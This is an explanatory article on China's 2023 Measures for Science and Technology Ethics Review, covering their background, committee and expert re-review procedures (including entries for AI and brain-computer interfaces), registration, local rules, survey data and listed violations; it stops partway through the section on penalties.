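# China's 2023 Measures for Ethical Review of Science and Technology Activities

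## Science ethics rules in China before 2023

The Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial), or 2023 Measures, are Chinese rules that require universities, institutes, hospitals and companies to have an ethics committee review certain research and development projects. Ten state bodies led by the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) adopted them on 7 September 2023, and they took effect on 1 December. They matter for AI because they subject software developers to a procedure that Chinese regulators had built mainly for medicine and biology. They also require a second review by outside experts for seven kinds of work, four of which involve AI or systems that connect people to machines, such as brain implants linked to a computer.

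### How ethics review works

In an ethics review, people with no stake in a research project examine it before the work begins. The project leader submits a written application that sets out the aim, plan, possible harms and funding source, along with a consent form if people will take part. The institution's own ethics committee reads the application, normally meets to discuss it, and votes. For a drug trial, the members ask whether the expected benefit justifies the risk to patients and whether patients can understand what they are agreeing to. For an algorithm, they consider fairness, data handling and whether the system stays controllable.

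The committee can approve a project, demand changes or refuse it with reasons, according to *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), an English translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. After a refusal, the work may not start, and the applicant can appeal in writing only to the committee that refused. The committee also checks on approved projects and can suspend or end them. In an ordinary case, no government official takes part in the decision. Because the institution judges its own projects, Chinese rules on the subject often address the committee's independence.

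### Ranks of Chinese rules

Chinese authorities issue rules at several ranks, and a rule's rank determines which punishments it can create. Laws, such as the *Law of the People's Republic of China on Scientific and Technological Progress* (2021), rank highest. Article 107 of that law prohibits research and development that compromises scientific ethics. Articles 10 to 16 of the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021) limit the penalties that rules of each rank can create. These penalties are punishments by a government body, such as a fine, the confiscation of gains or the loss of a licence.

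| Rank | Who issues it | Example | Penalties it can create |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | The 2021 law on scientific progress | Every kind; only a law can restrict personal freedom |
| Administrative regulation | State Council, China's cabinet | The 2019 regulation on human genetic resources | Every kind except restriction of personal freedom, within the limits of existing laws |
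| Departmental rule | Ministries and similar bodies | The 2016 rules on medical ethics review | Warnings, notices of criticism and capped fines, where no law or regulation covers the matter |
| Normative document | Ministries and other offices | The February 2023 rules on research involving humans | None |
| Party-state opinion | General Offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council | The 2022 Opinions on science ethics | None |

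The form of the 2023 Measures suggests that they are a normative document rather than a departmental rule. A minister publishes a departmental rule by signed order. Li Bin, then the health minister, issued the medical rules in 国家卫生计生委's *涉及人的生物医学研究伦理审查办法* (2016) this way, as Order No. 11. The ten bodies behind the 2023 Measures circulated them under a notice with an ordinary document number, as the ministry's page, 科技部's *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023), shows. MOST also keeps the text in a website folder named "gfxwj", which matches the initials of *guifanxing wenjian*, the Chinese for normative document.

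If that classification is right, the 2023 Measures cannot create fines or other penalties of their own, and their wording is consistent with this. Article 47, as reprinted in Chinese in the policy collection *科技伦理相关政策汇编*, lists violations but leaves punishment to the bodies with jurisdiction, acting under laws, administrative regulations and other relevant provisions. In *企业或需自设伦理委员会*, written for the law firm Han Kun, 顾, 尤 and colleagues (2023) also observe that the 2023 Measures set no specific liabilities, so these must come from other legislation, including the 2021 law.

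### Medical review and the gene-edited babies case

China's health ministry issued trial rules on the ethics review of biomedical research in 2007 and replaced them with an order in 2016. The 2016 rules applied to medical and health institutions, so they did not cover university laboratories or companies that worked without a hospital. They governed research on human physiology, behaviour and disease, trials of new medical techniques and products on people, and the collection of samples and medical records. Researchers had to respect participants' wishes and follow the principles of benefit, non-harm and justice. Local health departments supervised the reviews, and national and provincial expert committees gave advice.

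In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes his team had edited when they were embryos. The team had aimed to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. On 30 December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, and gave two collaborators lighter sentences. The court found that the three had forged ethics review papers. It convicted them of practising medicine illegally because Chinese criminal law had no offence that covered the editing itself. An amendment in force since March 2021 made it a crime, in serious cases, to implant gene-edited or cloned human embryos.

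The forged papers are the part of the case that matters most for ethics review, because review by an institution's own committee protects nobody if a researcher can invent the approval. Article 47 of the 2023 Measures now lists obtaining approval by deceit, or forging it, as the first violation.

### The national commission and the first duties for AI

In July 2019, after He Jiankui's announcement but before his sentencing, the Communist Party's commission on reform approved a plan for a National Science and Technology Ethics Commission. The new body was to coordinate ethics governance across all fields, whereas the health ministry had dealt only with medicine.

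In September 2021, an expert committee on AI governance published ethical norms specifically for AI. They contain six basic requirements, including privacy protection and controllability, and 18 specific ones for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. MOST's announcement, 科技部's *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021), presented the norms as ethical guidance rather than a procedure that developers had to put their projects through.

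The December 2021 revision of the *Law of the People's Republic of China on Scientific and Technological Progress* gave ethics review outside medicine a statutory basis. Article 103 provides for the national commission and requires research institutions, universities and companies to review their activities in line with state rules. Article 51 also requires research institutions to establish a management system for research integrity and scientific ethics. However, for most fields other than medicine, the state rules Article 103 refers to did not yet exist. 顾 and colleagues describe the legislation and policy of these years as broad guidance with few provisions that an institution could put into practice.

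The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, placed a more direct duty on AI companies in its provisions on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022. These algorithms choose which videos, news items or products a user sees. Article 7 requires providers to have management systems and technical measures for science and technology ethics review, according to *Redefining Ethical Boundaries for AI-powered Research*, a guide by the law firm Zhong Lun. Since January 2023, a similar duty has applied to providers of "deep synthesis", the CAC's term for services that use algorithms to generate or alter text, images, sound or video.

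The CAC's provisions are departmental rules, so they could create penalties, and a provider that refuses to correct a breach of Article 7 risks a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. But Article 7 does not specify who should sit on a committee, what the members should examine or how they should decide, so a company could be required to have an ethics review system without knowing what would make it adequate.

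### The 2022 Opinions

On 20 March 2022, the General Offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council published the Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics (the 2022 Opinions). They were China's first national-level guiding document on the subject, according to China Justice Observer's *China Regulates Norms of Science and Technology* (2022). Opinions of this kind are instructions to officials, and the two offices told all regions and departments to carry these out. The 2022 Opinions were meant to address problems including incomplete systems and uneven development between fields, according to CSET's translation, *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025).

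The document sets five principles for all research and development:

- Advance human wellbeing, which takes in economic development, social progress and the protection of the environment.
- Respect the right to life. Researchers should avoid harm to body and mind, protect dignity and privacy, let participants know and choose, and reduce, replace and refine the use of laboratory animals.
- Uphold fairness and justice, with respect for differences of religion and culture and without discrimination.
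- Control risks reasonably, prevent the misuse of results, and avoid dangers to social, public, biological and ecological security.
- Stay open and transparent, let the public take part where reasonable, and disclose work that raises major or sensitive ethical issues.

According to China Daily, Xiangli Bin, a vice-minister of science and technology, said the principles absorbed international rules and consensus and also reflected China's stage of development and its culture. The principles show both influences. Informed choice and limits on animal experiments are familiar from medical ethics worldwide. Social security, meaning a stable society, is a broader concern than the safety of trial participants, and it gives a committee grounds to object to software that harms no identifiable person.

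Under the 2022 Opinions, universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies have the main responsibility for ethics. They must look for ethical risks in their own work, deal with them promptly, and give any committee they set up the conditions to work independently. Every project needs at least a risk assessment or a review. Work that involves humans or laboratory animals needs a committee's approval, and an institution that cannot form a committee must commission another institution's committee to review the work. Institutions are also the first to investigate violations within their own organization, but a higher authority takes over if the institution itself or its head is suspected.

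The 2022 Opinions prioritize life science, medicine and AI. Under the Chinese text in *科技伦理相关政策汇编*, an institution must have an ethics committee if it both works in one of these fields and does research that touches an ethically sensitive area. The English translation joins the two conditions with "or", which would extend the requirement to every AI company. The Opinions do not define a sensitive area, so AI companies could argue that their research did not touch one.

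Much of the 2022 Opinions sets out work for the government. Officials were to write rules for ethics reviews and for handling violations, set standards for ethics committees, create a system to register them, and draft ethical norms for the three priority fields. The national commission was to list activities with high ethical risk. Institutions would have to register these activities, and outside experts would check their ethics committees' conclusions. The document also called for research, by 2025, on ethics legislation for the same three fields.

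MOST had published a draft of the 2022 Opinions in July 2021, and several changes made before the final version influenced later rules. The draft, translated by CSET as *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025), required a committee's approval only for work with high ethical risks to humans or animals. The final text extended this requirement to all work involving humans or animals. The draft did not include a second review by experts, and proposed only to study whether to make a list of high-risk activities. The final text has milder sanctions. The draft allowed permanent bans from research, whereas the final text mentions only temporary exclusion from government-funded work, along with the recovery of grants and the loss of honours or professional qualifications.

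The draft had also described the national commission as the highest advisory, review and regulatory body for science ethics. The final text omitted this description, and a reorganisation of Party and state bodies in March 2023 made the commission an expert committee under the Party's new Central Science and Technology Commission. MOST and the other ministries thus held day-to-day authority over the field.

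Large institutions began to carry out the 2022 Opinions before the promised rules existed. In October 2022, the Party group of the Chinese Academy of Sciences issued trial implementing opinions to the academy's institutes (中国科学院, 2022).

### The February 2023 rules and the gap for AI

Medicine was the first field to get detailed new rules. On 18 February 2023, four ministries and agencies issued the National Health Commission's *Measures for Ethical Review of Life Science and Medical Research* (2023), which the national commission had already adopted. 魏 and 许 (2024), in *解读《涉及人的生命科学和医学研究伦理审查办法》发展负责任研究与创新*, point out that these rules extended review to more institutions and more types of research. The rules now covered universities and research institutes as well as hospitals, and their definition of research explicitly included data about people's health and behaviour.

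The rules gave committees 30 days to examine an application, or generally 72 hours in an emergency such as an epidemic. More than half of all a committee's members had to agree to a decision, and researchers had to return to the committee before changing an approved plan. Article 53 required projects on a list of high-risk activities to meet further state requirements, but nobody had yet published such a list.

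These rules covered AI only when it was used in life science or medical research involving people. A hospital needed approval to test a diagnostic program on patients, but a company ordinarily did not need it to train a chatbot on web pages or develop software for a self-driving car. Even within medicine, Article 32 allows institutions to skip review for studies that use lawfully obtained public data or anonymised data, if the work harms nobody and involves no sensitive personal information or commercial interests. The rules mention companies mainly as partners of a hospital, university or institute, which must put the joint project through review. The rules also did not cover animal experiments or the creation of new organisms unless they involved human participants, samples or data.

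In April 2023, *简评《科技伦理审查办法（试行）（征求意见稿）》* (顾, 尤 and 郑杜, 2023) noted that the medical rules were increasingly complete, while in AI many companies were setting up ethics committees of their own accord. These committees had no common standard to meet, and each company could decide which projects to send to its committee. The government intended the 2023 Measures to address problems including unclear responsibilities and nonstandard procedures, according to Xinhua's *China unveils trial guideline on review of sci-tech ethics* (2023). MOST had published a draft on 4 April 2023, less than seven weeks after the medical rules took effect. *Setting Ethical Guardrails for R&D* (Li, 2023) called the final text's measures for research and development in all sectors "comprehensive and generic".

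## What the 2023 Measures require: committees, review and expert re-review

MOST accepted public comments on the draft Measures from 4 April to 3 May 2023, according to China Briefing's *Ethical Review of Science and Technology in China* (2023). The Party's Central Science and Technology Commission approved the revised text, and MOST published it on 8 October. The draft would have put the rules into effect as soon as the government issued them, but the final version set the date at 1 December, which gave institutions 54 days from publication to prepare.

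Five of the ten issuing bodies belong to the central government: MOST, the Ministry of Education, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), the Ministry of Agriculture and Rural Affairs, and the National Health Commission. Three are national academies: the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the Chinese Academy of Engineering. The other two are the China Association for Science and Technology, which brings scientific societies together, and the Science and Technology Commission of the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the armed forces. Although a military body helped issue them, the 2023 Measures contain no separate procedure for military research, and the supervisors they name are all civilian. The CAC, which had already placed ethics duties on algorithm providers, was not among the ten.

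China Law Translate and CSET have both published English translations of the final text. CSET also translated the draft, and AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, has the full version as *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews (Draft for Feedback)* (2023). CSET's translation of the final text is doubtful in a few places that affect who must seek a review and how many experts take part. In those places, the Chinese text on MOST's website is more reliable.

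### Which projects need a review

Article 2 requires an ethics review for four kinds of research or development:

- Work with human participants, including tests, surveys and observation, and work that uses human biological samples or personal data.
- Work with laboratory animals.
- Work that involves neither people nor animals directly but may create ethical risks for life and health, the environment, public order, sustainable development or similar interests.
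- Any other work that needs an ethics review under laws, administrative regulations or national provisions.

A company that trains a model on its customers' records uses personal data, so its project can need a review even if nobody takes part in an experiment. A model trained without personal data can still need one if it might, for example, disturb public order. The 2023 Measures set no minimum level of risk for this category. Article 52 defines an ethical risk only as a risk in research or development that someone identifies from an ethical perspective, which is little help to a software team with a borderline project.

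The decision therefore depends on a risk assessment, which Article 9 requires for all scientific and technological activities. The ethics committee writes the institution's assessment method and guides researchers in using it. If the assessment places a project under Article 2, the project leader must apply for a review. *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考* (周维佳, 孙悦 and 周吉银, 2024) points out that institutions have few methods for assessing risk and find it hard to quantify. It suggests that each institution set up a department to develop methods with its ethics committee.

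### Who must have an ethics committee

Article 4 keeps the two conditions from the 2022 Opinions. An institution must have an ethics committee if it works in a field such as life science, medicine or AI and its research involves an ethically sensitive area. The 2023 Measures still do not define "ethically sensitive". Other institutions may set up a committee if they need reviews. 顾 and colleagues expected the duty to cover developers of new drugs and medical devices, but wanted regulators to specify more clearly who else it covers.

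Under Article 13, as under the 2022 Opinions, an institution must commission another institution's committee if it has none or if its own is not up to the task. The final text extended this requirement to people who have no institution, such as independent programmers. CSET mistranslates this addition as referring to an institution that has no committee "and has no personnel to carry out S&T activities". 周 and colleagues confirm that the Chinese text covers people without an institution, and note that such people previously had to attach themselves to a research institution. They also ask how a committee would check the quality of an outsider's work after approving it.

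A committee needs at least seven members, including a chair. Article 7 requires experts in the relevant science or technology, experts in fields such as ethics and law, members of different sexes, and someone from outside the institution. The draft had also named sociology. Committees can still appoint a sociologist because the list of fields is open, but they are no longer prompted to include someone who studies effects on society. In ethnic autonomous areas, the final text requires members familiar with local conditions, whereas the draft called for institutions to consider members from minority ethnic groups. Terms last up to five years and are renewable.

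The institution must give the committee money, an office and the necessary staff, and take effective steps to let members work independently. The committee writes its own charter and rules on conflicts of interest, and members with a conflict must stand aside. However, the 2023 Measures do not specify who appoints the members and require only one outsider, so a company's seven-member committee could include six of its employees.

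Formal independence also does not guarantee a careful review. 周 and colleagues describe committees that merely stamped applications because researchers faced tight grant deadlines. The final text adds two possible remedies to the draft, though neither is compulsory. Under Article 4, the government is to explore specialised and regional review centres, and Article 41 encourages institutions to have their ethics reviews certified.

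### The ordinary review

The application must cover the project's aim, plan, risks and funding, its safeguards and emergency plan, the team's experience and ethics training, conflicts of interest, and the source of any data, samples or animals. If anything is missing, the committee must list everything it still needs in a single notice, so it cannot delay a project through repeated requests for documents.

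The chair or a deputy chair leads the review meeting, and at least five members must attend, including members from the different categories in Article 7. The committee can question the applicant and invite outside advisers, who do not vote. If it wants changes, it can approve the project on condition that they are made or require a new review. Any decision, including a refusal, needs the support of at least two-thirds of the members present, which means four votes if five or six attend and five if seven attend. A three-to-two vote therefore neither approves nor rejects the project, and the 2023 Measures provide no way to break the deadlock.

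The committee normally has 30 calendar days from accepting the application to reach a decision. It can extend this period in special circumstances, but the final text requires it to state the new limit. If an applicant appeals on sufficient grounds, the committee must decide again. The draft made this second decision final. MOST removed that rule but did not add an appeal to anyone else.

After approval, the committee must review the project at least every 12 months. The project leader must report any change in the plan or outside circumstances that may alter the ethical risks. The draft Measures required a project to pass any new review before the changed work continued. Under the final text, the committee first recommends whether to continue or pause, and holds a new review only if necessary. This gives the committee more discretion in cases such as a software team changing a model many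 times during development.

When several institutions work together, the lead institution may arrange for them to accept each other's reviews. The draft Measures would have required the lead institution to set up a system for cooperation. A project with foreign partners must pass the reviews that each partner's country requires.

### Sector rules and the "spirit" of the Measures

The voting rule differs from the one in the February 2023 medical rules, which require the support of more than half of all members. 周 and colleagues say the change was meant to make reviews workable outside medicine, especially for small institutions and new committees. Which rule requires more votes depends on a committee's size and attendance. A 15-member committee needs eight votes under the medical rules, but only four under the 2023 Measures if five members attend. A seven-member committee with everyone present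 needs four votes under the medical rules and five under the 2023 Measures.

Article 54 deals with such conflicts by giving priority to a ministry's special rules for its own field if they fit the "spirit" of the 2023 Measures. The draft was stricter and did not allow the special rules to have lower requirements. As the voting example shows, it is not always clear which of two requirements is lower. 顾 and colleagues thought the new wording gave ministries more freedom to adjust reviews to their sectors and indirectly gave companies more room. But they found it left unclear which standards an institution should follow. For medical research on people, they expected both sets of rules to apply, with the health authorities' requirements possibly taking priority.

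### What the committee examines

Article 15 requires every project to have scientific and social value, risks that are reasonable in view of its benefits, and practical plans for controlling those risks. Projects with human participants also need fair recruitment, clear consent forms, and arrangements for treating or compensating anyone who is injured.

For data and algorithms, Article 15(5) adds several requirements:

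- The collection, storage, processing and use of data, and the development of new data technology, must follow national rules on data security and personal information.
- The project needs suitable plans to monitor data security risks and respond to emergencies.
- The design, implementation and application of algorithms, models and systems must follow principles including fairness, justice, transparency, reliability and controllability, and meet the relevant national requirements.
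- The assessment of ethical risks and the emergency plans must be reasonable, and the protection of users' rights must be comprehensive and appropriate.

The much narrower draft applied the principles to the research and development of algorithms and systems, but did not mention models, their application or users' rights. Under the final text, a committee that reviews a recommendation system should consider how the system will affect its users as well as how the team builds it. CSET's translation leaves out the reference to national requirements, a phrase that can bring other regulations on algorithms into the ethics review.

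These standards list what a committee should consider but don't define what is sufficient. They set no maximum error rate, test of fairness or required level of human control. Two committees could examine the same model in good faith and disagree on whether it is transparent. MOST also deleted a requirement to check whether the proposed method and timing of publication were appropriate, although applicants must still state how they will release their results.

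### Simplified and emergency reviews

A committee can use a simplified procedure for projects whose risks do not exceed those of daily life or a routine health check, for small changes to an approved plan that do not affect the balance of risk and benefit, and for follow-up reviews of projects without major changes. The chair assigns at least two members to the review. If they reach a negative view, have doubts, disagree, or ask for a meeting, the case goes to the ordinary procedure, so only the ordinary procedure can refuse a project.

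In public emergencies such as an epidemic, committees can set up a fast track and should normally finish within 72 hours. A member with expertise in the field must attend, or the committee must invite an outside adviser who has it. For projects on the re-review list, the final text, unlike the draft, includes the expert re-review in the 72 hours. Article 39 forbids lowering the standards because of the emergency.

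### The seven activities that need expert re-review

MOST publishes the list of activities that need expert re-review, the second review by outside experts, and can change it. The original seven entries are:

1. Research on synthesising new species that have a major impact on human life and health, values, the environment or similar interests.
2. Research that introduces human stem cells into animal embryos or fetuses and then develops them into individuals in an animal's womb.
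3. Basic research that changes the genetic material in the nucleus, or the patterns of inheritance, of human reproductive cells, fertilised eggs or embryos before implantation.
4. Clinical research on invasive brain-computer interfaces, which surgeons place inside the body, to treat neurological or mental illness.
5. Development of human-machine fusion systems that have a relatively strong influence on people's subjective behaviour, psychological emotions, life and health.
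6. Development of algorithm models, applications and systems with the capacity to mobilise society through public opinion and to guide social consciousness.
7. Development of automated decision systems with a high degree of autonomy for settings that involve risks to safety, personal health and the like.

The only substantive change from the draft was in the third entry, where MOST added patterns of inheritance. The entries on AI and human-machine systems stayed the same. In the sixth entry, CSET's translation joins the two capacities with "or", but the Chinese word ordinarily means "and". Read literally, the entry covers only systems that have both. The 2023 Measures do not define these capacities or explain what counts as a "relatively strong" influence or a "high degree" of autonomy.

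Article 31 of the draft described the listed activities as ethically high-risk, although the title of the draft's appendix was neutral. The final text instead refers to activities that need expert re-review, but it still describes them as emerging activities that may create relatively large ethical risks. A company whose product is on the list can therefore argue that the government has not declared the product itself high-risk, but the company's duties are the same.

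### How expert re-review works

The institution's ethics committee decides whether a project is on the re-review list and does the first review. If the project passes, the institution sends the application and the committee's opinion to the competent authority, the provincial department or State Council ministry that supervises ethics review in that place or sector. Article 34 exempts projects from re-review if they already need a government approval that covers ethics.

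The competent authority convenes a re-review panel of at least five people, including both leading scientists in the field and experts in areas such as ethics and law. The draft had also listed sociology among these areas. CSET's translation of Article 28 could be read as requiring five scientists plus experts in ethics and law, but in the Chinese version five is the minimum for the whole panel. Experts must declare any direct interest in the project, and nobody may re-review a project that their own committee examined.

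The panel checks whether the committee's opinion complies with the law and national ethical requirements and reasonably assesses the risks and safeguards. The experts must consider the needs of technological development and conditions in China, so they can weigh a new technology's value against its dangers. The panel can only agree or disagree, and at least two-thirds of all its members must support the decision. The competent authority should normally reply within 30 days.

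The committee then makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion. A negative opinion works as a veto, because Article 47 makes it a violation to start listed work that has not passed both the ethics review and the expert re-review. The committee must check approved projects at least every six months. If the risks change in a major way, the project must go through both reviews again.

This system depends heavily on institutions to identify their own listed projects. 周 and colleagues warn that relying on reports from researchers and institutions is "far from enough", since researchers may avoid review and institutions may report late or not at all. They also expect panels to apply different standards while the procedure is new, so some could allow risky projects that others would stop.

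### An example: a robot that works beside people

Suppose a university develops software to control a robot arm in a workshop where people work beside it. Nobody approves the arm's individual movements, and no other approval regime applies to the project. The risk assessment places the project under Article 2 because volunteers will test the arm and it could injure them.

The university's ethics committee has nine members. It concludes that the seventh entry applies, since the software acts without human approval in a place where an error could hurt someone. Its members ask whether the volunteers understand the danger, whether a worker can stop the arm, and how the team will protect camera footage of people in the workshop. The reviews might then run as follows:

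| Day | Step | Votes and time limits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The committee accepts the application | It normally has until day 30 to decide |
| 24 | Seven members meet, and five vote to approve | Two-thirds of seven is 4.67, so approval takes five votes |
| 28 | The provincial department receives the request for re-review | It normally has until day 58 to reply |
| 55 | The department reports that four of five experts agree | Two-thirds of five is 3.33, so agreement takes four votes |
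| 62 | Six committee members meet again, and four approve | Two-thirds of six is four; this step has no separate time limit |

Work can begin on day 62, and the university must then register the project. If both bodies used their full 30 days, the reviews would take 60 days, plus time to prepare the request and make the final decision. Attendance can also change the result of a vote. On day 24, four votes in favour would not have been enough, but they would have been if one opponent had been absent.

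The committee's view of the arm's autonomy matters more. If it had decided that the arm was not highly autonomous, the project could have started after the first vote on day 24, with follow-up every 12 months instead of every six. The 2026 AI Measures, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, have since added rules for AI projects such as this one.

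## Registration, local rules and enforcement since December 2023

Under Article 44 of the 2023 Measures, an institution must register any activity on the re-review list on a national platform within 30 days of ethics approval. The university with the robot arm can start work on day 62 and has until day 92 to register the project. Registration informs the government about the project and does not require another approval.

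### Supervisors and required filings

MOST guides supervision nationwide and should seek the national ethics commission's advice on important matters. The competent authorities supervise institutions, convene re-review panels and coordinate ethics reviews in major emergencies. Article 40 divides this work by legal powers and administrative affiliation. A provincial hospital can easily identify its authority, but a private AI company may not be affiliated with any ministry.

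In Shenzhen, home to many technology companies, the city government's November 2024 plan, *深圳市关于加强科技伦理治理的实施方案*, makes the science and technology innovation bureau responsible for AI research and the industry and information technology bureau responsible for AI industries. A company that develops a model and sells products based on it could therefore have to deal with both bureaus. The plan also calls for on-site checks and bars applicants who breach ethical requirements from receiving city research grants, science prizes and honorary titles.

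Article 41 requires institutions to check the quality of their reviews, train staff regularly and keep track of listed activities. They must also make three kinds of filing:

| What the institution files | Deadline | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| A new ethics committee | 30 days after setting it up | Members, charter and working rules |
| An approved activity on the re-review list | 30 days after ethics approval | Project plan and the results of the ethics review and expert re-review |
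| Annual reports | 31 March | The committee's work in the previous year and the progress of listed activities |

Institutions must update the first two filings when the details change. They do not have to register ordinary projects individually. If a committee wrongly decides that a project is not on the re-review list, the platform will have no separate entry for it, and the competent authority may never learn of the mistake.

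### The registration platform

MOST built the platform into its existing online system for managing research programmes. The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China issued a user manual for it, *国家科技伦理管理信息登记平台建设项目用户操作手册* (2023), in November 2023, just before the 2023 Measures took effect. The platform has separate sections for institutions, ethics committees and listed activities.

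To register a committee, the institution's administrator enters its name and authorises someone to complete the form. That person adds the members and uploads documents, and the administrator checks the entry and sends it to MOST. To register a listed activity, a researcher enters the project plan. The ethics committee adds its own opinion and the re-review panel's, and the administrator submits the entry or returns it for changes.

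The manual describes how supervising departments can search and view these records, but not how they could approve or reject an entry. The list of committees shows each one's size, so an official could spot a committee with fewer than the required seven members. The manual mentions an automatic check before submission but does not explain whether it would catch such a committee. It also has no instructions for filing annual reports.

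Parts of the manual still call entries on the re-review list "ethically high-risk activities", as the draft Measures did, so a company that avoids the label in its own documents may see it on the platform.

On 19 January 2024, seven weeks after the 2023 Measures took effect, Shanghai's science and technology commission announced that the registration platform was open. In its notice, *关于开展科技伦理管理信息登记的通知* (2024), the commission told universities, institutes, hospitals and companies to register their ethics committees and listed activities using their existing accounts on the Ministry of Science and Technology's system. The notice set no separate deadline for committees formed before the platform opened.

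A search found no official counts of registered committees or activities, and the 2023 Measures do not require MOST to publish them. Without these counts, outsiders cannot tell how many AI companies have registered a committee, or whether anyone has registered a project under the three AI and human-machine entries that do not concern brain implants.

### What local rules add

Article 53 allows competent authorities to write their own detailed rules, and scientific societies to write guidelines for their fields. For *区域科技伦理治理的实践经验、问题及对策* (2024), Yang and Liu held interviews and discussions in Sichuan and drew on the experience of officials in Hunan. They recommended that provinces build up their own supervision, explore regional review centres and press institutions to set up committees. These recommendations suggest local supervision was still at an early stage.

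Hunan has since tied ethics reviews to public research money. Its rules, reprinted in *科技伦理相关政策汇编*, took effect on 15 October 2025 and apply to publicly funded projects in fields including life science, medicine and AI. The main steps are:

1. An applicant needs an approval document from an ethics committee, and the department running the programme must reject applications without one. The committee normally uses the simplified procedure at this stage. For programmes with many applicants, it can simply agree to the application.
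2. After the award, the committee holds a full or simplified review. It need not repeat a simplified review that already covered the project.
3. A listed activity also goes to expert re-review. If the project fails either review, the department cancels the award.
4. The institution must have ethics approval before it signs the project contract, which sets out its ethical duties and its liability for breaches.
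5. The department checks compliance during the project and again at the end. It can suspend or terminate a project that fails to correct a breach, and a breach with a relatively large negative impact prevents final acceptance.

Under these rules, applicants cannot compete for funding without a review. The first check may be light, however, because most applicants will not win an award and committees have little reason to study every plan closely. Hunan also tells departments to pay particular attention to generative AI when they choose projects, although the national re-review list does not name it. The funding rules do not apply to companies that pay for their own research.

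Chongqing's guidelines, *重庆市科技伦理审查操作规范指引* (2024), have applied since 1 February 2025 and are not limited to publicly funded work. They add AI to the kinds of work that need an ethics review, and define it to include buying, selling, operating and using AI products. Read literally, they would require a shop in Chongqing to get a review to use a chatbot. However, they are by their own description general guidance, and laws and regulations that provide otherwise take precedence.

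Chongqing requires more paperwork than the national platform does. Institutions must send details of each new committee to the city's science and technology bureau, and every committee must keep a ledger of the projects it reviews, including ordinary ones. An annual form covers the committee's budget and the number of reviews under each procedure, but not the number of projects refused, so officials could not use it to identify committees that approve everything.

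Some guidance covers a single technology, such as the 2024 national guidelines on brain-computer interface research, which ShanghaiTech University includes in its list of ethics rules. The re-review list also covers these interfaces when surgeons implant them to treat patients.

Individual institutions have also written rules. Donghua University in Shanghai adopted a charter for its ethics committee, *东华大学科技伦理委员会章程（试行）* (2024), on 30 January 2024. The charter repeats the four categories of work in Article 2 of the 2023 Measures, so it covers software that may create ethical risks, but its opening article is mainly about experiments on people and animals.

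### A survey of 313 institutions

The best figures on ethics committees come from a survey conducted from May to July 2024 and reported by Xia, Wang and Ge (2026) in *创新主体科技伦理治理能力建设*. The survey went to institutions that had carried out national projects in biomedicine and population health since 2016. The head of the ethics committee or of the office responsible for ethics answered for each institution. The researchers received 386 questionnaires and kept 313 after removing duplicates and institutions outside fields such as medicine, life science and AI. They do not report how many they sent, so the response rate is unknown.

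| Type of institution | Number surveyed | Had an ethics committee | Committee had fewer than seven members | Had a committee of at least seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical institutions | 53 | 53 (100%) | 0 | 53 (100%) |
| Universities | 99 | 86 (86.9%) | 10 | 76 (76.8%) |
| Research institutes | 72 | 56 (77.8%) | 9 | 47 (65.3%) |
| Companies | 89 | 17 (19.1%) | 13 | 4 (4.5%) |

Only four of the 89 companies had a committee large enough to satisfy the 2023 Measures. The 72 companies with no committee and the 13 whose committee was too small may still have complied with the rules on reviews, because they could commission another institution's committee. Xia and colleagues do not report how many did so. Some of these companies may also not have been required to set up a committee, if their research did not involve ethically sensitive areas.

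Committees at universities, institutes and companies also generally had too few members from ethics, law and sociology. Some institutions told the researchers that they lacked qualified reviewers, that standards varied and procedures were opaque, and that they did not follow projects closely enough after approval.

About 53% of companies had some rules on research ethics, compared with 86% of institutes, 95% of universities and all medical institutions. The companies' rules mostly covered experiments on people or animals, and few dealt with committees, emergencies or the review of a project from start to finish. More than 30% of companies had never held ethics training. In all four groups, training consisted mainly of lectures and reading official documents, with little practice in reviewing projects.

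The answers about risk were much more favourable. Of the 313 institutions, 299 said they actively assessed the risks of their work, including 84 of the 89 companies, and 67 companies reported a system for monitoring ethical risks. Most of these companies had no ethics committee, even though the 2023 Measures make the committee responsible for writing the assessment method. The survey relied on the institutions' own descriptions, so an informal discussion before a project might have counted as an assessment. The committee figures are more informative because it is easier to verify whether a committee exists.

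The survey is weak evidence about AI companies, because its sample came from biomedical programmes and the published results do not separate AI developers from other companies. Companies that ran national biomedical projects had probably dealt with ethics reviews before, so software companies without that experience may have done worse. But some large AI companies had set up committees voluntarily before 2023, and the sample may have missed them. The companies answered five to eight months after the 2023 Measures took effect, and companies may have set up or enlarged committees since.

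### Violations and investigations

Under Article 46, anyone can report a breach to the institution concerned or to the competent authority. Article 47 lists these violations by institutions and researchers:

- obtaining ethics approval by deceit, or forging or altering approval documents;
- starting a listed activity without passing both the ethics review and the expert re-review;
- starting other work without a required approval;
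- going beyond what the committee approved;
- interfering with or obstructing a review;
- breaking the 2023 Measures in any other way.

The last item could cover a company that fails to register its committee, although Article 47 does not mention registration. Under Article 48, committees and their members commit a violation if they show favouritism, abuse their powers, neglect their duties or use falsehoods to help an institution obtain approval.

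As under the 2022 Opinions, the institution normally investigates first, and the department above it takes over if the institution or its head is under suspicion. The 2023 Measures add that the provincial science and technology department arranges the investigation if the institution has no department above it, which would usually be the case for a private AI company. Competent authorities organise investigations of major cases, and for publicly funded projects the body that manages the funding is in charge.

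### Penalties under other laws

Because the 2023 Measures probably cannot create penalties of their own, the main source of punishments is the *Law of the People's Republic of China on Scientific and Technological Progress*. Article 112 applies to research, development or commercial use that compromises scientific ethics, and its sanctions depend on the case:

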